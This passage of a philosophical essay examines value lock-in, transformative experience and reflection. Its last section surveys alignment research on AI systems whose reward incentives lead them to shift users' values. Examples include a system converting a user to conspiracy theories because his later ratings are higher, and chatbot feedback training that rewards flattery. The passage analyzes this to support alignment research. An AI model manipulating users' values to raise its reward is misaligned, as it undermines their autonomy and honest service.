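People also cannot fully assess a future in which their current values are locked in, because they do not know everything that those values imply. This weakens the case for concluding from these objections that locking in current values is safer.

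One of Carlsmith's cases is a woman who believes that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, and would change her mind if she learned more about what this implies. To see the kind of thing she might learn, suppose that only ten people exist and that each has a miserable life worth −10. Someone could create ten more people with lives worth −8. All twenty lives would be miserable, but the average would rise:

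((10 × −10) + (10 × −8)) / 20 = −9

By her rule, adding ten miserable people is an improvement. She would surely want to know this before making the rule permanent. A society that locked in its principles today would take on many such implications without noticing them. Some would arise only in circumstances nobody had in mind when they adopted the principles, for instance if people could create conscious minds on computers.

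This reply defends some kinds of reflection better than others. The woman can discover the problem with averages by doing arithmetic, without new emotions or an altered brain, and her reaction to it comes from values she already has. A supporter of present values could therefore agree to a century of careful philosophy and still refuse anything that would change people more deeply.

Many people's present values require some reflection. The man with three inconsistent beliefs about suits and children may want to resolve the inconsistency. Another of Carlsmith's characters feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she realized that it came from a desire to impress a friend. Both have a reason to think harder that doesn't depend on trusting an unknown future self. But a person may no longer have such reasons once her values are consistent, well informed and satisfying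 to her.

### Going in stages

People who want deeper reflection can limit the danger by keeping part of the process familiar. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives up close, but is not much more intelligent than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, partly because it is so like him. He also imagines the ghost copying itself and founding a civilization, in which some ghosts try out new kinds of mind while others watch for trouble. He would be strongly inclined to defer to these ghosts at first, but would lose confidence in them as they became harder to understand.

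A society could follow a similar pattern. Volunteers could try an unfamiliar experience or alteration while everyone else stayed as they were and kept control of any permanent decision. The volunteers might be unable to go back, just as a reader cannot unread a novel, but the society could still decide not to follow them. In the example with 100 stages, if observers caught and reversed half of the harmful changes, the risk at each stage would fall to 0.5%, and the chance of getting through all of them would rise from about 37% to about 61%.

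That is a large improvement, but it leaves a 39% chance of going wrong. Stages also offer good protection against recognizable disasters but much less against subtle ones. Observers could tell if the volunteers had become cruel or had stopped listening to reasons, but could not easily tell whether something the volunteers had come to love was worth loving, because they would be in the same position as a human whose friends have all become vampires.

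### Treating the result as advice

People can reflect without committing themselves to the conclusions, just as a patient can ask for a second opinion without promising to follow it. Carlsmith suggests something similar when he describes his possible selves as candidate advisers whose authority depends on whether he chooses to listen. Circularity and under-defined values would be fatal if a single procedure had to settle what everyone should value, but they matter much less if the procedure only has to show people things they would otherwise have missed.

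Some advice can still deserve more weight than other advice. Suppose ten groups reflect separately, with different starting views, and hear the arguments in different orders. Nine conclude that people should stop treating animals cruelly, but the groups split evenly over population ethics. A realist could take the agreement about animals as evidence of a moral truth, while an anti-realist could take it as a sign that the conclusion doesn't depend on where a group started or which arguments it heard first, which may matter to her too. Neither would have a good reason to commit permanently to one side of the dispute about population ethics.

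All ten groups could share a weakness, so their agreement is not proof. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like being won over to a new morality. Ten groups that tried the candy might reach the same conclusion, and people who had not tried it would be right to ignore them. They would have more reason to listen if the groups could offer arguments that made sense to someone who had never tasted the candy.

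People cannot treat one kind of reflection as advice. If everyone alters their minds at once, so radically that nobody could follow the reasons for the new values or reverse the change, no one will remain who could reject the result. In this case the objection counts against the reflection itself, not just against deferring to its conclusions. Such a step would be close to lock-in, since it would permanently exclude the values people had before.

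A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend would not have to accept Voldemort's values. If he would become such a person under certain conditions, that is just another fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. But he can do this only while he is still himself, so he needs to learn where his reflection leads before he becomes someone who would approve of it.

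## From one person's choice to a whole society's

Conclusions about one person's choice of values may not carry over to a whole society. Carlsmith's friend needs to consult only himself about which values to accept, but a society has many members who disagree, and the people who will live longest with its decision are children or have not been born yet.

It is unclear whether a society has values of its own. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) discusses how transformative experiences complicate decisions for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. Sebo and Paul think that groups can be transformed too, even if groups are not conscious. A company can adopt values by announcing them, or show what it values by what it does. If it hires new staff or changes a policy, its priorities may shift in ways nobody foresaw.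 The same can happen to a household that takes in a new roommate, or to a country that opens its borders.

A society's present and later values can therefore conflict much as a person's can. The problem of unknown experience applies less directly to a society, because only its individual members can find out what a new way of life is like, and it will be different for different members.

### Nobody to ask

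Someone thinking about having a child can ask parents, although she may not know which of them she resembles. Blackford calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown", because it would change what people value and because nobody has been through it, so there is no one to ask.

Predictions about life without aging are hard to settle in advance, because no one has lived that way. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring. Richard Momeyer replied that the world is too varied for that, and that desires such as hunger keep coming back. Aubrey de Grey, who researches ways to extend life, expects people who no longer age to develop an extreme fear of death. Blackford notes that de Grey admits to a fear of driving, and suggests that this may be a personal quirk.

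Societies more often than individuals must choose a change without being able to learn from others who have already made it. Blackford points out that a society can learn from others that have already changed, unless it is among the first to change. If all of humanity changed together, there would be no other society to observe.

In "On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism" (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2022), Lyreskog and McKeown argue from three premises that people may be unable to choose some enhancements rationally.

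1. A choice is rational, by a person's own values, only if she considers enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough relevant information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements would be transformative experiences, or would lead to them.

They illustrate the first premise with a game show. A contestant who wants to win as much money as possible must choose between an orange, fluffy box and a purple, shiny one. She knows several facts about the boxes, but they don't help her choose until the host tells her that purple boxes always contain the bigger prize. Someone considering an implant that would give her an IQ of 500 may be in a similar position. She could know exactly how the implant works and still not know whether she would value the life it gave her.

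Lyreskog and McKeown compare her with people who lived before anyone went into space. Many astronauts have since described an "overview effect", a feeling of connection with humanity and nature that comes from seeing the Earth from a distance. It does not always make them happier. Buzz Aldrin came home from the Moon with no sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. Later astronauts could read such accounts before they left, but seeing the Earth from space still changed them.

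This example also casts some doubt on the second premise. A candidate may not learn from the accounts what the view is like, but she can learn that many astronauts come home feeling more protective of the Earth and that some come home unhappy. As Dougherty and colleagues argued, she can use that information without knowing what the experience is like. The argument is therefore most convincing for the first people to try an enhancement, who have no accounts to read.

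Lyreskog and McKeown accept that a person could still rationally choose a transformative enhancement to explore new states of mind, or to fit in with friends who already have it. They also doubt that governments should ban such enhancements, since people are free to have children without knowing what that will be like. They would rather give people more support in deciding, as parents' groups do. But parents' groups help largely because some members already have children. No adviser could tell the first person with an IQ of 500 what to expect, though advisers could still ask her good questions.

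Blackford's incremental approach, with its repeated stocktakes, partly solves this problem, because the people who take each step can advise those considering the next. If volunteers had lived to 130, people wondering whether to live to 150 could ask them about their experience. Blackford thinks that governments and individuals may be able to justify only cautious first steps at any one time. He compares the project to building a medieval cathedral, which took several generations.

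The approach works less well for a society than for a person. Long-lived volunteers could describe living among people with ordinary lifespans, but not a society in which everyone was long-lived and the same officials might stay in power for a century. Some effects would also appear very late. If doctors first gave a treatment to forty-year-olds, it would be 110 years before any of them turned 150. A review every ten years might find nothing wrong until most of the population had taken the treatment. Reviewers would have to wait for the effects they were worried about to appear, which could mean keeping the number of volunteers small for a very long time.

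### Choosing for other people

Someone who can foresee a change better than the person facing it may still not be entitled to make the decision for them. Akhlaghi's *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (2022) asks when people may interfere in someone else's transformative choice. In one of his examples, Jack wants to spend his life in the village where he and his childhood sweetheart, Jill, live. Jill has won a scholarship to a university elsewhere, and Jack considers trying to stop her from going.

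Akhlaghi argues that Jill has a right to "revelatory autonomy", a right to decide for herself whether to discover who she will become. He bases this right on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. It is stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core values, so it protects the choice to go to university more than the choice to try a first cheeseburger. On his view, Jack cannot justify interfering by claiming that university would be bad for Jill, because nobody can know this beforehand and her present and future interests may conflict.

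Other moral reasons can outweigh the right, for example when someone wants to go on a killing spree to find out who he would become. Akhlaghi thinks that even rational persuasion can violate the right, for example if Jack argues too forcefully or too early, or as if he knew what university would be like for Jill. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi worked, he accepts that people may sometimes give advice, such as factual information, when asked.

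Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reply that no such right exists. They argue that it could not cover many transformative choices and would cover many choices unlikely to transform anyone. But they agree with Akhlaghi that interference is justified less often than people usually assume.

The value of self-making supports freedom to change, and it also seems to protect people from changes that others impose. If Jill may go to university because the decision is hers, Jack may not secretly give her a drug that makes her want to go. However, Akhlaghi discusses only chosen experiences and leaves unchosen ones, such as a child's experience of divorce, for later work. Most people are in much the same position as that child when their society's values change, because nobody consults them first.

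Adults also cannot avoid making choices for children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deaf children should ideally receive cochlear implants before the age of three, so parents who wait for a child to decide have in effect decided against an early implant. Future generations are in a similar position, because any society they grow up in will shape what they value. Blackford describes Jonathan Glover's 1984 suggestion that our descendants might be thankful if we improved human intelligence so that they could understand more of the universe. Many people already value such understanding, which gives them some reason to agree with Glover. The descendants' thanks would add little to that reason, because descendants with different abilities might be just as thankful for those.

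Advance directives raise the opposite problem, because people use them to try to prevent a later change from having any effect. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing certain treatments if she develops dementia, then develops it and seems to want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that if dementia has transformed her, following the directive is like binding her to another person's preferences. Permanently locking in a society's values would be harder to defend, because the people bound by it really would be different people and, unlike many patients with dementia, could understand the decision and make it themselves.

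### Altruists who may change

Choosing for others can also transform the person who chooses. Sebo and Paul imagine a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible. She could go to graduate school, train as a lawyer, or work in finance and donate much of what she earns. In finance she might give away millions, but she might also stop caring about giving. She could take a summer internship to find out, but it may teach her little unless it also starts to change her. A society that tried out a new way of life in one city would have the same problem.

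Effective altruists try to be impartial, so it may seem arbitrary for the graduate to favor her present preferences over those of a later self who is just as rational and well informed. Sebo and Paul point out that impartiality also seems to require giving weight to her other possible selves, and to people in other countries and generations. If she set aside her own values even when deciding whose preferences count, she would have no clear standard for deciding. Sebo and Paul do not settle how far she should extend her impartiality, but they think effective altruists will tend to favor a wide view of whose preferences count.

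Unlike Jill's choice, the graduate's affects other people, because those she would have helped lose out if she stops giving. That is a good reason for her to protect her present commitment, perhaps with a binding pledge, even though this limits her later choices. The same reasoning could justify a society in making it hard for later majorities to abandon protections for minorities, but it does not justify locking in all of the society's values.

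### When a government creates the approval

Governments sometimes have both the power and a motive to change people's values. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) criticizes the test that a nudge is acceptable if people judge themselves better off afterwards. He imagines a man who is deciding whether to adopt a child and would rather not. If the government nudges him into adopting, his values will change and he will be glad he did.

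| | Value of staying childless | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |

The nudge passes the test only because it changed his values. The government might instead ask whether he would approve both before and after. Pettigrew shows this test can fail too. Suppose the man now values parenthood at 128 and staying childless at 120, but as a parent would value them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet adopting would leave him with a life he values at 12 instead of one he values at 120.

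Pettigrew's solution is to ask, before and after the nudge, which option has the higher weighted sum of the man's present and later values. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores 99 in the second case:

(0.75 × 128) + (0.25 × 12) = 99

In the first case, adopting scores 38 and staying childless scores 12, so before the change the sum favors nudging the man to adopt. It still favors the nudge afterwards if he then gives more weight to his new self than to his old one. Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge the man, although the man's present values oppose adoption. In the other case, staying childless scores 120, so the government should not nudge him.

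That verdict is less reassuring than it looks, because with these numbers the sum favors adopting as long as the later self gets more than about 3% of the weight. A government that could make people intensely satisfied with almost anything would easily pass this part of the test. Pettigrew's main safeguard is that citizens set the weights and officials must have good evidence of what those weights are or would be. He also rejects nudges that exploit people's indecision to give them ends they would not have chosen, and compares such nudges to party propaganda in schools.

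Officials would find it very hard to apply this safeguard to a whole population, because citizens give different weights to their later selves and one policy affects them all. A nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise, but a citizen may be unable to opt out of a change in her entire society.

Pettigrew's argument therefore supports protecting people from governments that want to change them, and Akhlaghi's supports leaving adults free to change themselves. Children need a different rule because someone will inevitably shape their values. The closest equivalent for them is an upbringing that leaves them able to question that upbringing and, if they wish, reject it.

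### People who do not want to change

Blackford acknowledges that many people, but not all, value openness to change, and he expects some clashes of values in modern societies to be permanent. If a woman wants to grow and her neighbor wants above all to keep his traditions, her wish gives him no reason to change with her.

Pettigrew compares a person's present self to a chief executive who decides for all her selves. Nobody has that authority over other people's values. A majority vote would not obviously grant it, because the losers of an ordinary election keep their opinions and can try to reverse the result, whereas winners who permanently changed everyone's values would also remove the opposition.

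Blackford makes a related point in response to Ted Chu, who thinks humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" far more advanced than humans. Some readers may find this inspiring, but Blackford argues that nobody has to adopt a goal that serves none of their own values. He also doubts that there is any cosmic purpose that would require them to.

People who oppose change have no better claim to decide for everyone. If one objector could stop all change, the result would be close to lock-in, and people who wanted to develop would have to live by the objector's values.

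Where possible, it would be better to let people choose separately. Suppose that, judged by their present values, 70 members of a community of 100 would each gain 10 points from a permanent change, and the other 30 would each lose 15.

Everyone changes: (70 × 10) − (30 × 15) = 250

Only the 70 change: 70 × 10 = 700

If nobody changes, the total is 0, so someone who considered only shared paths and added up the points would choose to change everyone. Separate paths give a much higher total, and nobody has to change against their will.

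The second calculation assumes that the change does not affect the 30 who refuse it. If each of them lost 5 points from living among changed neighbors, the total would still be 550. But if each lost 20 points, perhaps because employers hired only enhanced workers, each would do better to accept the change and lose 15, so they would be free to refuse only in a formal sense.

### Changing at different speeds

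Separate paths would also provide some of the predecessors that a single path lacks, because communities that changed slowly could see what had happened to faster ones before deciding whether to follow. Sebo and Paul suggest that small and large groups may need different approaches. A very cautious group may miss good futures because its members cannot yet imagine them, while a very adventurous one may pursue goals its members barely understand. A small group can be more adventurous because its mistakes would not harm the rest of humanity unless they spread.

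In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal predicted that people would alter their bodies so much that humanity might split into two or more species, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Blackford worries that if altered and unaltered people lost the considerable spontaneous empathy people now feel for one another, they might stop cooperating or even fight. The slower group could be at the mercy of the faster one, so they would need rules that both groups accepted and that the stronger one could not easily break.

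Movement between the groups might also go only one way. A young woman in a slow community could leave and have the treatment, but someone born with altered abilities might never be able to experience ordinary human life. Suppose that both groups have children at the same rate, and that 5% of each generation leaves the slow community without anyone joining it. After 20 generations, its share of the population would have fallen to about 36% of what it was at the start:

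0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The community's elders might want to stop people from leaving. Doing so would preserve its values by denying young people the freedom that Akhlaghi defends. A fair arrangement would have to let them leave, even if the community eventually disappeared.

A society has to make some decisions collectively. People who share an atmosphere need common rules about it, and a weapon that one community builds can threaten all the others. But the society can still avoid making these decisions permanent and let its members disagree about how to live.

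### Changes that people now welcome

A society that moved only as fast as its most cautious members might have blocked the changes in attitudes to sex and war that Blackford welcomes. He adds that people today might be glad such changes were hard to foresee.

Their approval does not by itself prove that the changes were improvements, since anyone can list past changes she approves of. Blackford himself notes that a country's policy can have results that its citizens would once have rejected but may later welcome because the policy gave them new standards.

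Reasons that earlier people could have recognized would be better evidence that a society's values have improved. Suppose a king starts a war to make his country safer, and the war leaves it weaker. Someone could show him that he was wrong by his own standards. If he fought for glory instead, and his descendants simply stopped caring about glory, their preference for peace would not show that he had made a mistake. Many real changes involve both kinds of reasons. People have defended sexual taboos partly by making claims about harm that evidence can test, but also because they held chastity sacred, which evidence cannot refute.

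The variety of past values, like Lackey's examples of punishment, gives a moral realist a reason to doubt her own values. An anti-realist can be grateful that her ancestors could not lock in their values, but this gives her no reason to leave her descendants free unless she also cares about what they will want.

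## How AI systems might treat changing human values

People who build AI assistants have to decide in advance what an assistant should do when its user's values change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food.

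An assistant that held Alice to her first instruction forever would freeze her values as they were on the day she gave it. But if it were trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it could steer her toward contentment with a bad diet, because soothing her worries about her health might please her more than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

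Unlike philosophers, engineers cannot leave open how much weight Alice's earlier and later values deserve. Whatever score they train the assistant to maximize will favor some of her values over others, even if nobody intended it to.

### A model of a person whose values change

Researchers often describe an AI system with a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, earns a reward, and brings about a new state of the world that depends only on the current state and the action. Researchers train the system to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. In alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act according to people's preferences or values, the reward represents how highly a person rates what the system does. The standard model assumes that these ratings never change.

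Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Their model also tracks the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects her ratings, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this as well as the outside world. In symbols, the model consists of:

- S, the possible states *s* of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states θ of the person
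- A, the actions *a* that the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* leads to the new states s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the rating that a person in state θ gives to action *a* when it turns *s* into s′

Alignment can be defined by a function U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ of states and actions. Two such definitions can score the same history differently because they use ratings from different cognitive states.

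### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of the paper's examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings depend on which state he is in.

| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

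Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system plans three steps ahead. If the values he holds at each step rate that step, the totals are:

Always show them: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

Never show them: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

The system should therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate at first and love afterwards. Showing him the theories scores 300 if all three steps are evaluated using the values he ends up with. It scores −300 using the values he starts with, in which case the system leaves him alone.

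Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment.

| Definition | What the system maximizes | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ratings by the values he holds at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | Ratings by the values he ends up with | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Ratings by the values he starts with | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Ratings by the values he would have held at each step without the system | Leaves him alone |
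| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with policies under which his values develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | His current rating of the next step only | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | Ratings by one set of values that the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | No single total; it looks for a policy that none of his possible selves rates below inaction, and that cannot be improved for one of them without making it worse for another | Leaves him alone |

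Several definitions that protect Bob fail if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. A system that optimizes initial reward would keep him one and, if he somehow recovered, would try to convert him back. Myopic reward would also keep him one, because it always serves his current values.

Maximizing initial reward can even turn people against the values it is based on. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. A system that maximizes his initial ratings encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

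Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid these mistakes mostly by doing nothing, which is not always best. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had more energy. Her ratings match Bob's exactly, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no definition that uses only these ratings can do both.

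They conclude that each of the eight definitions either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny and use invented numbers, but a few simple failures are enough to show that a definition does not work in every case.

### Why satisfaction rewards influence

Real-time reward resembles the rule, discussed earlier, that people should pick the life that best satisfies the values they will have while living it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximizes real-time reward will always permanently change a person's values if it plans far enough ahead and her average ratings after the change are higher than they could have been without it.

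Suppose a system can achieve an average rating of at most 5 per step for someone with her present values. If it permanently changed her values, it could achieve an average of 6, but making the change would lose 1,000 points. After more than 1,000 steps with her new values, the total would be higher than if her values had stayed the same. If the loss were larger, the system would only have to look further ahead. Her present objections are part of that loss, so they cannot prevent the change if the system looks far enough ahead.

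Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that plans only for the next click will favor clickbait, even though people who see a lot of clickbait lose trust in the system's recommendations.

Existing training methods are closer to some of these definitions than to others. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues find that recommendation systems that learn by trial and error come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual method for training chatbots on human feedback can come closest to final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

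### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every cognitive state the person could reach rates a policy π at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total rating from a person in state θ. This resembles the rule that both the present and the later self must approve a change, except that far more selves have a veto, including some that may never exist. Suppose an assistant could teach Bob to check his sources, but could instead turn him into a conspiracy theorist. That possible Bob might object to the lessons, and his objection would be enough to rule them out. So the rule may let a system help someone less when it has more ways to corrupt them.

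Inaction can also be hard to define. Researchers studying social media's influence have compared recommendation systems with a chronological feed, random posts and no platform at all. An assistant that millions of people use every day has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing.

### Changed values or a tired participant

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows how a person's ratings would change. In practice, it would have to learn this from what people say and choose, and their answers can vary even if their values stay the same.

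In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much such answers vary. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers analyzed the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

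On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

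These rates do not measure how many people changed their values. Someone who completes all five sessions sees each repeated pair ten times. If she chooses patient A in the first four sessions and patient B both times in the last, she has given her usual answer 80% of the time. Someone who chooses A every time except for two slips also has a rate of 80%. The first person may have changed her mind about who deserves a kidney, but the second probably has not.

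In a study by Keswani and colleagues, participants with more consistent answers tended to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been getting tired or may have been working out what mattered to them. An AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but it cannot tell the two apart from the choices alone. The researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

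This instability already makes people harder for AI models to predict. Models trained on the participants' answers were wrong about 5 to 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable one, depending on the type of model. The study covers only two weeks of hypothetical choices by people who do not allocate kidneys professionally, so it provides little evidence about transformative change. But it does show that a system that always followed its user's latest answers would often be following noise.

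### Assistants that hold people back

A system can also fail to follow a real change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this risk with a mathematical model of people who all have personal AI assistants. The authors work at Google DeepMind. In the simplest version, one user has values V, her assistant has a picture M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions:

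dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user toward its picture of her with strength α, while experience pulls her toward E with strength w. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ, so it is always somewhat out of date. If conditions change at a constant speed, the user ends up behind them by this many steps:

(α + λ) / (λw)

The paper's simulations normally set w to 0.05 and λ to 0.1. With those values, a user is 20 steps behind if her assistant doesn't influence her, 40 if α is 0.1, and 120 if α is 0.5. The lag is shorter when the assistant learns faster. If α is 0.5, raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag from 120 steps to 40.

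The effect can spread from individuals to a society. In one extension of the model, institutions adapt to what people value, and people adapt to their institutions. If both adapt at the same rate, society changes at half the speed it would under outside conditions alone. If assistants also influence people, with α and λ both at 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed. Tomašev and colleagues describe such effects as value lock-in. In most of their results, values still change, but late, which is a milder problem than values becoming permanently fixed.

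To reduce the lag, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that influences the user less when her values are far from E and updates its model of her values faster. This works in their simulations, where the assistant can measure the gap. A real assistant would have to estimate which values suit the new conditions, and the simulations are built on the assumption that people should adopt those values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights. If a society were becoming crueler, an assistant that slowed the change in its users' values would do some good.

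The paper cites Paul in its case against freezing preferences, arguing that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they grow. Paul's view only partly supports this argument, because she thinks a person may also reasonably decline such experiences. An assistant that quietly steered someone toward or away from them would take that choice away.

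Tomašev and colleagues also appeal to Pettigrew's weighted sum, and point out that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to future selves. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle how much weight future selves should get.

### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. Building on Carroll and colleagues' model, they propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being within five limits, which they call meta-preferences:

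- It should not increase conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- She should not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she judges it by the preferences she has at the end.
- It should not move her preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
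- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her future options.

Designers would set these, rather than the person herself, so they are not quite meta-preferences in the ordinary sense. If she wanted to change a great deal, the designers might have instructed her assistant not to help. Kanwal and Tran accept that their list is only one possible set and that it depends on value judgments.

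The limit on factual errors is an improvement because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, whereas Diana can take up exercise without believing anything untrue. But the limit would still allow some troubling changes, such as the one caused by Carlsmith's imaginary novel, which turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods.

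The requirement that people endorse the result shares the weakness of final reward, since a system could meet it by producing people who approve. Kanwal and Tran therefore need the limit on influence to prevent manipulation. To apply that limit, the system compares the preferences θ_t that it expects her to have at each time *t* with those it would expect under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. It then adds up the differences, and the total must not exceed a budget B:

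Σₜ d(E[θ_t with the system], E[θ_t under the baseline]) ≤ B

Here *d* measures distance and E is an expected value. This formula handles transformative change badly, partly because a lasting change uses up the budget again at every step. Suppose a woman's preferences move 2 points from the baseline and stay there. If the system measures them once a week, a budget of 20 lasts ten weeks, even if she is delighted with the change. The formula would handle a passing influence better than one that helped her become a different person.

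The other problem is that averages can hide large changes. Suppose an experience is equally likely to move someone's preferences 5 points in one direction or 5 points in the other. Her expected preferences stay the same, so if they would also have stayed the same under the baseline, the formula gives an influence of zero, even though she is certain to change a great deal. Designers could fix this by averaging the distances instead of the preferences, but they would still need to know which changes were possible.

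An assistant that tries to preserve people's options because this seems safer could easily apply the rule too narrowly. It might advise an undecided woman to put off having a child, since she can still have one later and cannot undo becoming a parent. If it gave the same advice every year and she followed it, she would eventually lose the option of having a child.

### What developers' own documents say

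Some AI companies publish the principles they want their models to follow. Tomašev and colleagues point to OpenAI's Model Spec and to the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, which Joe Carlsmith co-wrote. These documents set out objectives, prohibitions and ways of resolving conflicts. Because the principles are written down, people can inspect and revise them more easily than values a model has absorbed from thousands of ratings.

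According to Anthropic's constitution, rules make a model more predictable, but they "fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly, while judgment can adapt to situations that nobody foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues think an approach that favors judgment should cope better with changing circumstances.

That seems right for Alice, because a model with good judgment could ask why she has changed her mind and treat a passing craving differently from a considered decision to worry less about food. But preferring judgment to rules does not settle whose values the model should judge by. If Alice has considered the matter and her present and earlier values still conflict, the model has to favor one set or find a compromise.

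A shared document also creates a risk that no single user would notice. In another extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues add a pull toward one set of values the developer chose, and differences between communities shrink even when people have little influence on one another. Each person may feel free to change while many others change in the same direction. A society would then lose some of the variety that lets people learn from those who live differently.

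### A change that the user cannot evaluate

None of these rules can determine whether a change is worth making if the user could not have evaluated it beforehand. Suppose Alice asks her assistant whether she should spend a year in a monastery, which might change her values in ways she cannot foresee. Real-time and final reward require ratings she can only give later. Initial reward requires her present rating of a life she doesn't understand. ParetoUD requires ratings from every person she could become, and if the assistant cannot list those people, inaction is the only option it can be sure satisfies the rule.

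An assistant could estimate the missing ratings from other people. Carroll and colleagues suggest studying enough people in different cognitive states to learn how their ratings change, assuming that different people can share the same state. An assistant with data on thousands of former novices would know far more than Alice could find out alone. But it would still have to work out which of them she resembles, and it would have nobody to study if the change was new.

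Even perfect estimates would not resolve the conflict between her present and later values. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own model, in which the eight definitions still conflict even though the system has every rating in advance.

An assistant needs to know less to apply the limits on factual errors and lost options. It can correct Alice's false beliefs about monasteries and help her arrange a shorter stay first without knowing who she will be at the end of the year. This way, it can help her decide without deciding for her. If she goes, it should not treat her old preferences as orders when she returns, unless she had asked it to hold her to them. Even then, it would have to decide how long to do so.

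It is harder to protect Alice from changes that she never decides on. Over ten years, an assistant that chooses what she reads and whom she meets might change her as much as the monastery would, without her ever facing a decision. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting. Regularly comparing her values with a written record of her earlier ones could help, but Alice should probably do this without the assistant, which may have influenced how she now interprets what she wrote.
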